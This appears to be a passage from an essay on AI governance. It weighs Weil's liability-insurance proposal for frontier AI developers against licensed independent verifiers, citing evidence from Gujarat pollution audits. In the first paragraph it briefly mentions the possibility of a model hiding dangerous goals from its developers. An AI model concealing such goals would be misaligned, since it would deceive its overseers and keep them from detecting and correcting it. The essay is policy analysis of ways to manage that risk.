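Weil suggests several ways to deal with this. Insurers could be required to publish their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators already do for reactor accidents. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses. He also argues that tighter security and closer monitoring reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. That is probably true of many precautions, but an insurer would have little reason to pay for research on whether a model is hiding dangerous goals if no such model had ever caused it a loss.

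Even for ordinary losses, an insurer may take a long time to discover its mistakes. If a serious loss has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores the risk has an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. Until a loss occurs, it can charge less than its careful competitors and take their clients. Weil answers the related objection that nobody has the data to price AI risks by noting that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. Insurers can charge more when they are unsure, which would reward developers for being open. These points give good reason to expect that insurers will set a price, but less reason to expect that it will be accurate.

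According to Weil, supporters of IVOs believe the government can keep verifiers honest by licensing them and revoking the licenses of lenient ones. Verifiers would also want to protect their reputations. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even under Gujarat's old system, and they think reputation matters more in markets with a few large firms. But they add that very concentrated U.S. markets have not reliably produced honest reports without oversight.

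A government can check verifiers without redoing all their work, so Weil goes too far in replying that a government able to tell good verifiers from bad ones would hardly need verifiers. Gujarat's regulator didn't have to visit every factory, because engineering colleges could repeat a sample of the measurements. ARI similarly expects the government to run short of examiners before it runs short of expertise. A small team of excellent public examiners could therefore supervise a much larger private industry.

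The government would need that team under Weil's plan too. He says officials could oversee ordinary insurance without AI expertise, by setting minimum coverage and checking that insurers can pay. But he also wants public oversight of the extreme risks that insurance doesn't price, and officials can't oversee those risks unless they can judge an assessor's work.
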